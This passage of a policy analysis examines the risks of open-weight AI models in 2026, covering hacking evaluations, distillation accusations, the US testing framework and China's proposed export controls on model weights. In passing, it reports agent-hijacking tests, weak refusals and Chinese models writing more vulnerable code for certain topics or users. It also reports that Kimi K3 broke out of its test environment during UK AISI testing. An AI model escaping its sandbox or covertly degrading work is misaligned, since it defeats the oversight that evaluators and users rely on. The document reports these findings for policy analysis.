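The risk an open release adds depends on what attackers could already use. Someone who can get past a closed model's safeguards has the same capability before an open model catches up, so the open model mainly gives them privacy and protects them from a ban. Other attackers gain more. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2, then the best open model, completed an average of 11 attack steps. Its successor as the best open model, Kimi K3, averaged 17 and completed the whole attack once. Another open model at Kimi K3's level would add much less risk. A rule that delays open models would therefore have its largest effect on the first one to reach a new level, if the rule applied to every country that could produce it.

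The attacks of 2026 suggest that price can matter more to attackers than the newest abilities. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, which does not get as far but may be good enough against a badly protected company. Delaying Kimi K3 would not have affected attackers' existing use of DeepSeek models. But K3's abilities will become cheaper to use, and its published weights will still be available when they do.

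American agencies say that Chinese companies have kept the lag short partly by copying closed models. In September 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, of large-scale distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said that the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

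If the agencies are right, customers can copy some of a closed model's abilities from its answers, even though its weights are secret. Closed developers could lengthen the lag by checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious use, without any new rule on open weights. It is hard to say by how much, because Chinese labs also have skilled researchers and learn from each other's published models.

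This evidence all concerns hacking, and UK AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. A lag of the same length would help defenders much less in biology. A software company can release a fix in days, but a government may need years to pass and enforce a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its customers.

### Which official claims the evidence supports

When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He was right about who was leading, since American models were ahead in every comparison in this section. "Far behind" also fits Kimi K3's results on the hardest attacks, but not GLM-5.2, which in June 2026 matched American models that were only a few months old.

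Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking tests support him in that DeepSeek's agents put their users at risk, but they do not show that foreign AI is dangerous in general. Hugging Face, an American company, relied on a Chinese model for work that its American suppliers' models would not do, without any reported harm.

The Hugging Face case led David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, to argue that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. His argument is reasonable for reading a log of attack commands, which GLM-5.2 could already do. It would be a poor guide to limits on the most serious attacks in ExploitBench, where the best American models succeeded on about half of the flaws and Kimi K3 on none. Safeguards on closed models still withheld a capability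 there that attackers could not get by downloading an open-weight model.

The FBI's claim that attackers favour Chinese models is also well supported, because CrowdStrike and TeamT5 independently found heavy use of DeepSeek. All three are from the United States or Taiwan and look mostly at attacks on China's rivals, so they may miss groups that use other models. Their evidence supports better safeguards and monitoring of hosted services more clearly than it supports a ban on publishing weights. An FBI official told CyberScoop that the ordinary precautions that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months.

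On the Chinese side, Fu Ying was right that open models are easier for outsiders to examine. AISI could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using their developers' services, and Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu. The evidence is against her claim that openness also helps people solve the problems they find. CAISI reported DeepSeek's weak refusals in September 2025, and more than a year later the FBI still cited the lack of guardrails as a reason attackers chose DeepSeek.

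The Hugging Face case also supports the Chinese argument that users are safer with a model no supplier can withdraw or restrict. It is much weaker evidence that the argument holds in poorer countries. Hugging Face had skilled engineers and enough hardware to run one of the largest open models at short notice, and a ministry in Nairobi might not have these.

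## US policy in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary process for the government to test the most capable AI models before release. By August his officials had decided that it would not cover open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw if a later test goes badly. The officials were stricter about where a model came from, and in October the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

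### The June order on testing before release

Work on the order sped up in April after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Trump planned to sign a broad version on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects". Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

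On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which deals with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

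In the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which it chooses with the government. News reports usually describe them as 30 days before the public release. Trump's officials therefore expected a staged release, first to the government, then to organisations that could use the model to repair their systems, and then to everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model could also stage its release by giving partners the weights privately, but one careless partner could publish them early, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

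The order does not mention open weights, but it rules out using the testing process as a basis for mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, which plainly includes putting weights online. The clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

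The order is also meant to help defenders before attackers get similar models. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is a sensible use of the months before open models catch up, but the order makes no provision for defenders outside the United States.

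### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July shifted the debate in Washington towards open models and China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, Bessent also said that sanctions were "on the table", and there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

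The complaints about chips, theft and Chinese control are not about openness itself. They would not apply if an American company had published the same weights after training the model on lawfully bought chips and without copying anyone, though the worry that anyone could strip out the safeguards would remain.

Truth on the Market, a blog on competition law and economics, makes a similar distinction. It calls the complaint about Chinese exports a trade argument and finds it more plausible than the claim that free models will destroy the incentive to invest in better ones. Free models are little threat to that investment if customers keep paying for the best closed models, and customers who switch have decided that the best models are not worth the extra price.

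Technology companies feared that a measure aimed at China would restrict open models in general. On X, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an industry letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

Reports differ on how many signed it. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* gives two dozen companies and groups, CBS News gives more than 70 companies, and Lawfare lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 others. Most likely, the list grew after Huang posted it and journalists used counts from different days. If so, the highest figure is the most complete. The categories also differ, since CBS News counted only companies.

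The companies accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks" but argued against prohibiting them. Their main argument was that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse the attacks. Hugging Face's experience that month supports this argument, although a single case can't show how often defenders need an open model. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them servers.

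Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply rejecting the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, which would still allow the release of open-weight models that were safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells closed models that compete with free ones, though the reviews would also apply to Anthropic.

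The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since the companies' view that a ban would be a mistake is compatible with Amodei's view that a dangerous model should have to pass a test first. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* roughly supports both views. It traces the industry campaign to hints from officials that they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. It says the campaign was right to oppose a ban but "overshot its mark" by also helping to win open models an exemption from risk review.

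### The August framework and its exemption

Officials had finished the testing framework by 3 August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They went through it with the leading AI companies the next day. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), they did not plan to publish it, so nearly everything outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed sources.

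The White House framework for government review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open ones. It is most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but is voluntary even for them. Executives said that skipping the review would still be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

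Chinese open-weight models will not face testing either, according to Bloomberg's sources, who said officials told the companies this at the 4 August meeting. This is the best evidence available, because it addresses Chinese models directly and describes what officials said. Ramkumar's report in the Wall Street Journal could suggest otherwise, because it referred to an exemption for open models "made by U.S. companies", wording repeated in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. But in the Journal's account, only closed American models qualify for testing, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report. POLITICO's sources likewise described an exemption for open models in general (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

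The White House has not officially explained the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the abilities of the top American ones. That is true, but it is a poor reason for an exemption, because a weak open model would fall below the framework's threshold anyway. The exemption affects only open models strong enough to cross the threshold, which are the ones a tester would most want to see before publication.

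Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave different reasons at a conference in Las Vegas, saying that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. The wish to support American open models helps explain the exemption, but the objection to regulation does not, because the framework is voluntary for closed models too.

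The exemption limits the government's testing of Chinese models less than it seems to. Moonshot would be very unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA, and American testers can examine a Chinese open model without permission once its weights are out, as they did with GLM-5.2. But by exempting American open models, officials gave up a possible chance to test those before release.

They may have taken it back, since about a week after the meeting Wired reported a plan to add open models once they reached the "frontier level" of systems such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the plan as an intention and not yet a rule. Wired expected the change within months, but the White House had not published a revised text, a threshold or a list of models.

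Whether open models qualify depends on whether that level stays fixed or rises with the best closed models. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If open models had kept to the 4-to-7-month lag the UK AI Security Institute measured, one would have matched it between August and November, and a fixed threshold would have covered that model. If "frontier" always means the newest closed models, an open model that stays a few months behind will never qualify, however dangerous it becomes.

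Secrecy makes this worse for open-model developers than for large closed ones. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. OpenAI knew enough to submit its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, so the public might not find out if the government extended the framework to open models.

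Bessent has proposed a more formal approach, with an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages largely regulate themselves. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. In August it was unclear whether the proposal would become part of the June order or a separate effort.

### Labels and bans by country of origin

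Congress also considered a milder measure against Chinese models than sanctions. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models in domestic and foreign commerce and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the bill advanced in Congress on 1 September. The bill had not passed at that stage, and no later vote could be confirmed.

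Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards for praising openness at home and warning against it abroad. The criticism has some force if the announcements cover faults that American open models share, such as removable safeguards, but less if they cover faults found mainly in Chinese models. If the government announces that a model seldom refuses harmful requests, a hospital may avoid the model, but a criminal may download it.

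*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, collects some of the evidence of faults in Chinese models beyond weak refusals. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a topic such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the topic was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

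Results like these worry buyers even if they run the model on their own servers, because the fault is in the weights. The results do not show that anyone put the fault there on purpose, since a model trained to be wary of Tibet may do worse work whenever the subject comes up. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, but argues that users should not bear the burden of proof in critical systems. Open weights alone do not make a model easy to hijack, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, as the institute also points out, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests.

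The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and services from their systems and exclude them from procurement, according to an Energy Department notice of 27 October cited by Global Times (2026). The reasons included data security and supply chain risks.

The data-security reason is strong for DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to the company's servers, but weak for a copy of the weights on an agency's own machines, which need not send anything to China. The supply-chain reason applies to both, because a local copy can still write bad code. Neither reason has much to do with proliferation, since a federal agency that deletes its copy of DeepSeek protects itself from these risks but does not stop a hacker from using the model against it.

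The order does not apply to private companies, and two of the largest American cloud providers sell access to Chinese models. Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's R1 to its customers, and Amazon made Zhipu's GLM-5.3 generally available in October, the same month that the government told its own agencies to stop using a Chinese model.

### Where export controls can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work against open models even though published weights cannot be recalled, but only if the controls are applied at the right chokepoints.

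The June directive to Anthropic was crude, but it took effect immediately because Anthropic ran the models itself and could switch them off.

Applying Khawam's point to Kimi K3 means looking for things that someone can still withhold, most obviously the chips needed to train its successor. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot gets a large part of its computing power from about 20,000 Nvidia chips that it uses through an agreement with Alibaba. If the United States could cut off that supply, it would slow Moonshot's next model but would not affect existing copies of K3. Such controls also have to cover chips that Chinese companies rent remotely, which the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule addresses.

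American closed models are another chokepoint, if their developers can block the accounts that Chinese companies use for distillation. Using either chokepoint, the government would slow Chinese AI in general, delaying Moonshot's next model, for example, whether or not the company published its weights.

Officials could also pressure the companies that host open models. If Washington made American cloud companies liable for hosting K3, their customers would lose a convenient supplier. This would be more a domestic rule than an export control, and its effect would be limited because a customer in Nairobi could rent the same model from a Chinese or European company.

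Export controls would work best before a model's weights are published, but even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. The US government restricts exports of inputs to Chinese models but has chosen not to apply export controls to the publication of American ones.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute thinks the United States should compete with Chinese open models instead of trying to keep them out. It reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also reports that by April 2026, Chinese labs' models accounted for more than 45% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

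Part of the appeal is price, because any company with servers can offer an open model and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Licences matter too. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. The institute adds that American companies publish open models irregularly, which makes it hard for startups to plan around them.

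Its proposal would attach a condition to the antitrust protection that the leading American labs want from Congress. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and the labs want protection from it so that they can work together against theft and distillation. One lab could then warn the others about a suspicious customer without fearing a lawsuit. In exchange, any lab that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

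The evaluation would be well timed, because the developer would still hold the only copy of the model. Labs would also have a reason to accept it, which the 2025 Action Plan did not give them. But the institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because a model must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without revealing the lab's secrets.

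It is narrow because an American model that is clearly better than the Chinese ones gives buyers a reason to switch but also gives attackers new capabilities. The schedule could make this worse. A lab that must release a model to the public by June will want the evaluators to finish by then, so the evaluators would need to be free to say no without the lab losing its antitrust protection.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also argues for American open models, on safety grounds. He argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will cede the field to China. Safer open-weight models would help users who want a well-behaved model, including most companies and governments, but would do much less to stop attackers, who can pick the least safe model available.

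The White House has not clearly made open-weight AI a priority. Its August 2026 national security technology strategy lists AI among 15 critical areas but never mentions open weights (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

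### Which objection each measure serves

The table sorts the year's measures and proposals by the objection behind them. Objections to openness would apply equally to American open models, while objections to Chinese origin would also apply to closed Chinese models.

| Measure | Status | Objection it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing framework as presented in August | In use, voluntary | Neither; it covers only closed American models |
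| Extension of testing to open models | Planned in August, not publicly confirmed | Openness |
| Mandatory reviews of open and closed models (Amodei) | Proposal | Dangerous capability, including in open models |
| Sanctions, or liability for hosting Chinese models | Under discussion in the summer | Chinese origin |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in Congress on 1 September | Chinese origin; it promotes American openness |
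| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Ordered by late October | Chinese origin |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled open releases (Manhattan Institute) | Proposal | Mainly Chinese origin; the risk evaluation addresses openness |

The only binding measure in the table concerns Chinese origin. The measures that address openness are all voluntary, unconfirmed or still proposals. There is a reasonable case for acting on origin first, since an agency can quickly remove a suspect product, while nobody has found a good way to make published weights safe. But measures against Chinese models do little to limit proliferation, because attackers can also misuse American open models.

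## Chinese policy in 2026

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage open source. Three months later, his government proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the weights of China's largest models abroad. Officials promised that open-source releases would get one automatically, so the proposal doesn't flatly contradict the speech. But it seems to turn publishing a large model into an export that needs a government licence.

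### Xi's speech and the new AI organisation

Webster disagrees with observers who took Xi's line about open source to mean that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk, and the rest of the speech supports Webster's reading. Xi offered four views on international AI development. He first called for openness and shared benefit, and then for efforts to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He closed by asking for better measures "to guard against loss of control".

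Webster traces the pairing of development and security to 2014, when Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. A Chinese regulation on generative AI also gives the two equal emphasis. In Webster's reading, the leadership knows the two goals can conflict but insists on both.

Xi did not say whether developers could publish any particular model. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights ten days later, a day ahead of schedule. Webster points out that Beijing could have stopped the release, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. That inference is reasonable for Kimi K3, but the release is weak evidence of how officials would judge a stronger model.

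At the same conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. It aims to close what Chinese officials call the "intelligence gap" facing developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched more than a decade ago. They argue that in both cases Beijing set up an institution to serve developing countries before Washington or anyone else proposed an alternative. WAICO's main resource is access to models, rather than the development finance that the bank relied on.

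The comparison is imperfect because a bank can decide who gets a loan, whereas anyone can download Qwen without joining WAICO. Cheung and Wang themselves say that China had already provided the benefits. In July, a Kenyan ministry whose government joined would therefore have gained little new access to models. Membership became potentially more valuable in October, when the Commerce Ministry promised members easier terms under its proposed export controls.

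### Proposals for tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars have argued in recent years for tiered governance, in which the rules for releasing a model depend on how sensitive it is. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable where Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers could release it after filing with a regulator.
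- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers would need a security assessment and would face substantive export controls.
- **Core technology that affects national security:** developers would in principle not release it openly, or would do so only in a limited and strictly controlled way.

Another speaker, Gu Lingyun, worried that once people alter a model and pass it on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where it went. Western researchers make the same point when they argue that releasing a model amounts to proliferation. But Gu also called China's open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", because an institution that holds the weights does not depend on a foreign supplier.

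Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, would go further and have the government draw up a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. The second category could be very broad, because most strong coding models can find some flaws, and defenders want that ability.

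None of these proposals was law, and the fact that a court hosted the event did not give Chen's proposal official status. By late July, however, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

The Commerce Ministry, which writes export rules, had also called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite a Reuters report of 7 July. Officials raised the possibility of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This suggests they were worried about losing valuable secrets as well as about misuse, since even a harmless model can help a competitor who steals it.

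### The export-control draft

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in Announcement 48, adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 6 AI technologies that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

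The government has revised this catalogue regularly since 2001. According to ChinaTalk (2026), it had recently used the catalogue mainly for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. In 2020, Beijing added algorithms, which are closer to AI, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

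The new licence requirement would cover a large model's "core technology", including its weights, source code and architecture, as well as methods for training it and running it faster. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
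- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The first threshold is the same figure that Biden's officials and California's legislators used, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. This threshold alone would have had no immediate effect. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no Chinese model released by 20 October had used more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

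The second threshold, 2 trillion parameters, is better suited to Chinese models. Many of them, like DeepSeek's R1, use only a small part of the network for each token, so their training compute is low for their size. In October, four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were smaller, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the threshold. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could avoid the rule by building one with 1.9 trillion.

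The third threshold is the hardest to predict. Officials would look at rankings by major testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, but the draft does not name any. The rankings could measure a model's overall performance, specialised abilities, frequency of use, training efficiency or safety. A cheap model far from the frontier could therefore need a licence because it was popular. Read literally, the rule could also apply to a model because it was among the ten safest in the world.

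These thresholds mostly identify valuable models, and identify dangerous ones only indirectly. A small model with unusual skill in virology could fall below all three. The AI items in Akin's list cover hacking but not help with biological or chemical weapons, which Huang's list would have included. The biomedicine part of the draft would ban exports of techniques for giving pathogens new functions, but the ban would apply to the laboratory technique and not to a chatbot that explains it.

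### The "important data" condition

Reports differ on whether the controls would apply only to models trained on "important data", which could decide whether Kimi K3 is covered. A Bloomberg report from the day of the announcement, carried by The Straits Times, says the controls would apply to models that were trained on such data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. In Chinese regulation, important data is broadly information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. By this account, developers could export a model of any size without a licence if they had not trained it on important data.

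Akin treats important data as a separate item in the draft. A model trained on such data and offered as a service would need a licence, as would any model that met one of the three thresholds, whatever its training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal agrees and describes two exceptions to the data item. A developer could be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data it used and it met several further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. It could also be exempt if the important data were lawfully available to the public. The firm warns that a model covered by either exception would still need a licence if it met one of the thresholds.

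The lawyers' reading is more likely to be right, because two firms went through the draft item by item and ChinaTalk's account of the thresholds is consistent with theirs. On that reading, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would be enough to bring it under the controls if Moonshot had not already published the weights.

Under a stricter rule for "core data", the most sensitive category, the ministries would ban the export of models that are trained on such data and offered as services. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model could fall under the data rules even if the original data never left China.

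### Attack tools and the ministry's reasons

Another proposed ban covers AI technology for generating malicious code and altering it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence instead. This distinction makes sense for specialised products but is harder to apply to a general model, which may find a flaw for a defender and write an attack on the same flaw for someone else.

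The ministry, which would issue the licences, explained its concern in questions and answers that ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, published in full. It said that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained such technology, they might endanger both China's national security and the common security of humanity. It also called on countries to work together on the risks of AI technology spreading and of people losing control of it. This reasoning is very close to the Western argument about proliferation.

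Other reasons were economic. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the catalogue would help prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. ChinaTalk also sees the controls on frontier models as mainly economic, because they protect intellectual property, but treats those on hacking tools as a matter of state security. It adds that Xi does not separate the two, and that he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

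An export control would also not stop hackers inside China from using Chinese models to attack foreign governments, because no technology would have to leave the country. CrowdStrike says a China-linked group carried out such an attack the day after the draft came out.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

The ministries would exclude technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. This exclusion clearly covers Kimi K3, but an unpublished model is not yet public.

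The ministry's answers suggest that publishing such a model would count as an export, since they list "open-sourcing AI technology" among the kinds of technology export that would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences. The ministry said this would allow exporters to export as soon as they file. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety, encourage open-source* translates this as allowing exports to "proceed upon registration".

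Some doubt remains because the ministry also said that the central test was whether restricted technology moved from inside China to outside. If Alibaba put a new model on ModelScope, its own Chinese site, and uploaded the same file to Hugging Face a week later, the second upload would seem to be exempt because the weights were already public. The first might not meet that test because it took place in China, although foreigners could download the file from there too. The ministry did not address this case, and a final rule that ignored it would leave an easy way around the licence.

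Other ways of selling a restricted model abroad would be treated differently, as the table shows for a model that can be exported only with a licence.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft and the ministry's answers |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Newly published weights | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence |
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
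| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installation on someone else's servers abroad | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

A Kenyan ministry that wanted a private copy of a closed Chinese model would have to wait for the Chinese government to license it, but could use the same model through an API without a licence. API access could be cut off, but it would let the developer keep the weights secret and watch for misuse.

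Publishing weights gives up both advantages, yet the ministry promised to make it easy. In the answers, the ministry mentions no safety test that open-source developers would have to pass first. If the licence is truly automatic, officials would learn about a release beforehand but would not judge its safety. Still, once companies have to file before publishing, officials could delay a filing or narrow the exception without building a new system.

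The promise also applies only to technology that needs a licence, so a developer could not use it to publish a banned attack tool. But if somebody published one anyway, the exclusion for public technology might apply to everyone else's copies. The drafters may have seen little point in controlling a file that is already widely available online.

The ministry promised WAICO members "more convenience and support" for exports needed to build their capacity, share technology and write rules together. It did not say whether this meant faster licences or access to models unavailable to other countries. Open models would be available to everyone, so members would benefit most when a Chinese company kept a model's weights closed and installed it privately in their country. The controls would therefore let Beijing offer its partners exports that it could withhold from others.

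### Registration and the end of the comment period

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way on that date. This requirement applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must give details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal.

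They must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reversed that deal through a security review. Under the new catalogue, they could refuse a licence instead.

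It is less clear whether a company has to register before it publishes weights. A permissive open licence allows people abroad to use the model, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register. Exporters have to judge for themselves, so a cautious developer would probably register. Registering is not the same as asking permission, though, and the promised automatic licences will not exist until the catalogue is final.

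ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration. It thinks Beijing wants better data on what companies export before deciding what to license. It also points out that developers have a reason to publish their largest models quickly, because anything already public when the rule takes effect will be exempt. If many do, the draft will briefly speed up the releases it was meant to control.

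The public comment period closed on 15 November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), and no final catalogue appears to have come out by then. The licences and bans were therefore not in force in early December, although registration was.

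The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. This may help explain why the draft has so many exceptions for the ways Chinese developers already do business abroad. Some companies therefore probably knew roughly what the draft would contain.

### What developers changed

Chinese developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. They also report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights.

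The release dates help separate the possible causes. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the export draft. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Tencent did the same with Hy4 before releasing it in early November. Only Hy4 clearly came out after the draft, and developers would have done much of the work on each model before releasing it.

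Official pressure is still a plausible reason for the cuts. A company that knew the government was about to ban exports of AI attack tools would not want officials to mistake its general model for one. But developers had other reasons too. Kimi K3 had broken out of its test environment during UK AISI's tests, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. American officials were discussing sanctions, and a foreign bank or cloud company might hesitate to use a model known for helping hackers. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, may also have meant it when he said in November that models would soon reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm", first in hacking and then in biology.

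The effect of the cuts depends on how the companies made them. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI security company Fangcun AI, favours removing offensive material from the training data, which he considers a good balance between cost and effectiveness. This kind of filtering held up well in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, but those covered biology, where filtering probably works better than it does for hacking. A tester would have to fine-tune a model for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out how much ability was actually removed.

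DeepSeek was not among the three companies, although attackers seem to prefer its models. The cuts also affect only new releases.

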